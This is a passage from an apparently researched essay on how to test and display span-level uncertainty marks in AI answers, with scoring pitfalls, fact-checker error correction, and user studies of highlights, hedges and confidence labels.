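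| Merges the two marked true claims into one | Precision rises from 60% to 75% | Fix the division into claims before the test |
| Marks whole sentences | Recall can reach 100% | Count the true claims under each mark |

In a very crude example of padding from *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score for factual precision. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because a model can restate its safest fact in new words. *Core* counts only selected core claims. A fixed list like UNCLE's goes further, because extra facts earn no credit and a missing fact can't count as correct.

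Marking nothing can also raise a system's score if many answers in a test contain no errors. In SHROOM-Visions, annotators found nothing to mark in 15.5% to 25.5% of the answers, depending on the language. On those answers, a system scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. A system that never marked anything would therefore average an IoU of about 0.16 to 0.26. The systems tested left 30.7% to 46.0% of answers unmarked, well above the annotators' share. Testers can remove this effect by reporting two figures, one for the overlap on answers with errors and one for the share of error-free answers that the system left unmarked.

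Giving every model the same finished text to mark is the best protection against padding, omission and splitting, because the model cannot choose the claims and the tester decides in advance where each one begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues did this in one of their two settings for LoVeC. A model can still mark too broadly, so the test must still penalize marks on true claims.

But marking someone else's text is a different skill from marking one's own. A model that knows Curie shared the prize in 1903 will catch "1901" in the fixed text, although it would never have made that mistake itself. So a model that knows more can score higher without being better at judging its own doubts. Testers also need models to mark their own answers, written to cover a fixed list of facts.

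### When the fact-checker is wrong

Large tests rely on a program to decide which claims are false, and its mistakes do not simply cancel out. The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues used found 81% of inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged items. Suppose a checker with those error rates judges 2,000 claims in the same proportions as the worked example:

| | True value | With the checker's verdicts |
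|---|---|---|
| Mark precision | 60% | 55% |
| Recall | 75% | 47% |
| Error rate among plain claims | 6.7% | 20.3% |

Precision hardly changes, but the measured error rate among plain claims triples. Of the 1,500 plain claims, 1,400 are true, and the checker wrongly rejects 224 of them. It also correctly rejects 81 of the 100 false ones. Most of the apparent errors are the checker's own, which would make a good marking system look useless.

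A tester who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. The observed rate is 0.81*r* + 0.16(1 − *r*), where *r* is the true rate, so *r* = (0.203 − 0.16)/0.65, or 6.7%. This works only if the checker is equally reliable on marked and plain claims. It probably isn't, since claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for the checker. People should therefore verify a sample from each group, with most of the effort on plain claims, where errors are rare and the checker's mistakes distort the result most.

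The correction doesn't help if the model and the checker have learned the same error. If both have learned that Curie won in 1901, the model leaves the year unmarked and the checker accepts it. A checker that compares claims with a reference answer, as UNCLE's does, is less likely to make this mistake than one that relies on what it learned in training.

A checker may also respond to wording. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a test in which the tester adds a phrase with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", and compares the scores before and after. Any change is a fault in the checker. For marked answers, the tester can also add and remove the marks. If a question mark after "1903" makes the checker more likely to reject the year, the marks will seem more accurate than they are. Removing all marks before the check avoids this problem.

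### A test with hidden text

A tester could adapt the tests of Ithaca and Aeneas, which hide letters and measure only how well the models restore them. To test the marks, the tester would also need to include damaged letters that leave faint traces and gaps that nobody could restore.

Suppose a letter contains the invented line "Mr Bunbury paid £14 for the carriage on Friday". The tester blurs the "nb" in "Bunbury" in the image, then cuts out "carriage" and "14". The rest of the letter mentions the carriage twice but never repeats the price. The model should restore missing information if it survives elsewhere in the document and otherwise leave a gap, so here it should restore "carriage" but not "14".

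Two models might transcribe the line like this:

> Model A: Mr Buṇḅury paid £[2 characters lost] for the [carriage] on Friday
>
> Model B: Mr Bunbury paid £[20] for the [carriage] on Monday

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred letters | Correct, with dots | Correct, without dots |
| Recoverable word | Correct, in brackets | Correct, in brackets |
| Unrecoverable sum | Gap of the right size | Invented sum, in brackets |
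| Undamaged text | Unchanged | "Friday" became "Monday" |

Counting correct words would give Model A 8 out of 9 and Model B 7 out of 9. That small difference hides Model B's two serious faults, an invented sum and a changed day with no mark.

Each kind of mark needs its own score. For doubtful readings, the tester knows which letters were blurred. They can measure whether the dots fall on damaged letters and, separately, whether dotted letters are wrong more often than plain ones. These measures match the two meanings readers give the papyrologist's dot. For restorations, the tester can apply a proper scoring rule to the model's confidence in each word, as in training. The tester could also give partial credit for a restoration with the right sense but the wrong word, under a rule set in advance.

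For gaps, the tester counts how often the model filled a space it should have left open and how often it left a gap where it could have recovered the word. The tester also measures how far off the model's estimates of gap size were. Every change to undamaged text counts as an error. Some test documents should have no damage, to catch models that add marks whether or not the text is damaged.

The choice of documents matters as much as the scoring. Augustus's *Res Gestae* would be a poor test, because a model could fill the gaps from memory. Letters an archive has only just photographed would be better, especially ones with odd names and unexpected turns, where the most fluent guess is wrong. The tester should also keep the originals private, since a published test can end up in training data.

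This test would not measure the hardest part of marking a biography, because the blur and the holes show the model where to be careful. Closing up some of the holes, so that the model has to notice from the sense that a word is missing, would make the task harder, but the evidence would still be in the document. A model could mark every damaged letter correctly and still state false dates from memory without expressing doubt. A perfect restoration can also repeat a falsehood if the letter's writer was mistaken or lying.

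## How readers respond to marked text

A mark on the right claim helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and checks that claim. Marks can also make readers doubt true claims or stop checking unmarked ones. Researchers have tested most of these effects, though often with marks that identified errors poorly.

### Marks inside long answers

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people aged 18 to 26 two long answers each, about a person, an event or a scientific topic. Participants could check only five statements per answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate. In one answer, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens software highlighted words and passages, listed them in order of doubt and explained what might be wrong with each.

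| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in verdicts could be due to chance, but the reductions in time and wasted checks were statistically significant. Nine participants said U-Lens made the possible problem within a sentence more concrete. But U-Lens also ranked the doubts, explained them and suggested what to do next, so narrower marks may account for only part of the gain. Every answer in the study had marks.

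Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared marked answers with an unmarked version. They asked 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had degrees, and none had medical jobs. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, of which four were right and four were wrong. One group saw plain text. Another saw the words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities. All participants could open links or search the web.

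| | Plain text | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Shading raised people's agreement with the model by about six points whether the model was right or wrong, so it did not make them more accurate. It did not significantly change how long they took either. The shading came from raw token probabilities, which mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, and the researchers left these uncalibrated to reflect current practice. The experiment is good evidence against that kind of mark, but it does not show how people would respond to accurate marks.

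A third group saw a diagram of the steps in the model's argument, with an uncertainty score for each. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for plain text, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for outside evidence. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because a separate analysis in the paper gives much lower click rates for the same group.

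### What the marks point to

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of choosing what to highlight in code suggested by an AI system. Thirty programmers took part. One version of the suggestions had no highlights, another highlighted the tokens with the lowest probability, and a third highlighted the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would be most likely to edit. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits with the second model's highlights. A token's low probability may reflect only a choice of wording rather than a need for editing.

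A mark can also prompt readers to check a figure that looks odd. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an AI search tool to choose a car. The tool sometimes reported a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the figure for the wrong seat position. People seldom asked a follow-up question when the odd figure was their only clue, but were more likely to ask when a colour also marked it as uncertain.

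Marks that show support can mislead in a different way. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to tag the parts of an answer that used facts from the question, and highlighted those parts for readers. Under time pressure, the highlights helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong answers more convincing. An answer can repeat its source accurately and still draw a false conclusion, so a § after a claim could lead readers to trust the reasoning around it too much.

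### Rejecting bad advice and good advice

If doubt marks made readers suspicious of everything, readers would make fewer errors but also lose useful information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. One group saw the less probable tokens coloured pink (below about 61% probability) or red (below about 37%). Another saw uncoloured advice followed by a fixed request to verify it. The table covers cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

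| | Plain advice | Coloured words | Fixed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 57% | 63.5% |

The colours made people reject more bad advice. They also seem to have made people reject more good advice, though that increase was not statistically significant. The two changes nearly cancel out. People also spent longer on coloured advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

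The fixed warning worked better on these questions, although it did not clearly improve people's overall estimates of the number of beans in a jar. Its effect may also wear off. Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, and each participant in their experiment answered only four questions.

Coloured words made people less willing to follow the model in this experiment and more willing in the medical one, although both used token probabilities from OpenAI models. This may be because Bo and colleagues had people answer alone first, which gave them an answer to fall back on. People facing a medical question beyond their knowledge had no such answer, and may have taken the unshaded words as reassurance. Neither study tested this explanation.

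### Hedges, colours and trust

The wording of a hedge can affect how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which people relied less on wrong answers hedged with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Strong hedges may put readers off altogether. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases:

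| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. But the gap between 4% and 68% is far too large to be chance. If a model writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's 1903" when it is 70% likely to be right, most readers will give the year little weight. That does no harm if they look it up, but if they don't, they disregard an answer that is probably right.

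Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested colours on a larger scale. They showed 4,927 US adults search results on nine topics, including inflation and vaccines. Highlighting reduced people's trust in the AI-written answers and their willingness to share them, even when green marked confident passages and orange marked doubtful ones. People also clicked less and spent less time on the highlighted answers, which suggests they were dismissing the answers rather than checking them. Li and Aral did not measure whether anyone caught an error, so we don't know whether the loss of trust was deserved.

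Labels on whole answers had small effects and did not help people separate true answers from false ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The false drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. People who saw a sign of the model's confidence rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The averages for true and false answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings as much as the truth of the answer did. The label's effect did not differ significantly between true and false answers.

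### Does unmarked text look safe?

The SPANUQ paper by Zhang and colleagues warns that readers may think text without highlights has been checked. Interviews suggest that this worry is justified. One U-Lens user admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another would never have checked a sentence that the software had not marked. Six of the 18 users raised concerns about fragmented reading or overlooked text. But a third user, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems in the unmarked text. In separate interviews by Warren and colleagues, one person took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer.

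These comments don't show how many errors people miss as a result. To find out, researchers could plant errors in unmarked sentences and compare how often people catch them with and without marks elsewhere in the answer.

Marks could still help overall even if readers do become careless. Suppose a reader of plain text checks 30% of the claims and so catches 30% of the errors. With marks, the same reader checks 80% of the marked claims but only 10% of the others. If the marks cover a share *r* of the errors, the reader catches:

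0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.1 + 0.7*r*

Suppose a reader checks 30% of the spans in an unmarked answer, but checks 80% of the marked spans and 10% of the rest when doubtful spans are marked. If checking a span always reveals its errors, marking helps this reader catch more errors overall only if more than about 29% of the errors are in marked spans. In the SPANUQ test, marking the most doubtful fifth of the spans would have covered about 55% of the errors, so this reader would catch 48.5% of them. But the chance of catching an unmarked error would fall from 30% to 10%. These checking rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the reader and the stakes. For a drug dose, even a higher overall catch rate might not justify making unmarked errors less likely to be caught.

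### How square brackets disappear

Historians have long had to deal with readers who overlook marks. An inscription from Philippi, in northern Greece, records decisions by Alexander the Great about the city's land. One damaged line has part of a verb meaning "they sent an embassy", then a gap, then a few letters of Alexander's name. The historian N. G. L. Hammond supported a restoration that would look like this in English:

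> they sent an embassy [to King] Alexander

Hammond called this "almost certain". The word "King" mattered because of a theory that official texts before about 331 BCE normally gave Macedonian rulers that title, and the inscription looked like an example.

Badian (1993), in *Alexander and Philippi*, restates an objection first made in the 1989 article "History from 'Square Brackets'". Badian argues that editors supplied "King" to support the theory, so the word cannot be evidence for it. The Greek for "to" might have stood directly before Alexander's name, with other words earlier in the gap. Badian offers "they jointly sent an embassy to Alexander" as one alternative, without insisting on it, to show that Hammond's version is not the only possibility. Badian accepts that a new inscription might prove the theory correct, but sees no evidence for it outside the brackets.

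This circular argument is easier to miss once the brackets are gone. Translators often leave them out, as in the English version of Augustus's chapter 34. A historian may then quote the translation, and someone else may cite the historian. Badian's own footnote quotes two of the proposed restorations in Greek with the notice "omitting brackets, not relevant here", but anyone who copies only the Greek can't tell which letters are on the stone.

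A language model could create the same kind of false evidence much faster. Suppose it writes "1901?" in an answer, and a user saves the year in a file without the question mark. If the user later gives the model that file as a source, the model can cite its own guess with a § after it.

### Choices for display

Warren and colleagues name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among products that show sources as citations or links, and Villavicencio and colleagues describe warnings about mistakes as ubiquitous on the major platforms. Marks on spans would have to improve on these existing links and warnings. Li and Aral found that links raised trust just as much when they were invalid. People judge better when to rely on an answer if they get useful information from a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people rely more on right answers and less on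 wrong ones, while explanations raised reliance on both.

A scoring system can produce more marks than readers find useful. Some people in the medical study used the shaded words as a guide to what needed checking, but others called them "visual noise". U-Lens users complained that sentence labels flagged too many sentences, and one was relieved to have only 12 points to consider. These comments suggest marking only the few most doubtful claims at first and letting readers ask for more, though they do not establish a maximum.

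Green marks for confident text seem a poor use of that limited space. In the car study, participants rated the search experience 4.2 on average without highlights, 3.9 with low-confidence highlights only and 3.7 with both kinds. Green could also suggest that someone has verified the text. However, in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, although the researchers had made up the answer and the scores.

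**Detail on request.** A highlight without a reason leaves the reader to work out what is wrong. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested ways of explaining why software had judged a review to be fake. Highlighted words often gave people extra work, and one participant could not understand what they meant. Yet eight of the 18 U-Lens users found its explanations too long or repetitive. A short reason that opens when the reader selects the mark, such as "repeated answers give 1901 and 1903", would address both complaints.

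**Copying and speech.** A mark also has to work outside the chat window:

| Form of mark | Pasted as plain text | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured "1901" | The colour is lost | The listener hears only the year |
| Note that opens on request | The note is lost | The listener must know that it is there |
| "1901?" | The sign stays, but its meaning may be unclear | It may sound like a question or go unnoticed |
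| "1901 (year uncertain)" | The warning stays | The warning stays |

Words next to the claim are therefore the safest way to mark uncertainty in text that people will copy. A warning at the end of the answer is less reliable, because a student may copy only the sentence about the prize. A developer could keep the colour on screen and have the copy button add the words.

Screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind people, generally do not announce colour and may skip punctuation, depending on the user's settings. Software can attach a text label to each highlight so that the screen reader says "uncertain" before the highlighted text. An underline or a symbol would help colour-blind readers, to whom orange and green can look alike. Listeners can't skim past a dozen spoken warnings, so a voice answer needs fewer marks than a written one.
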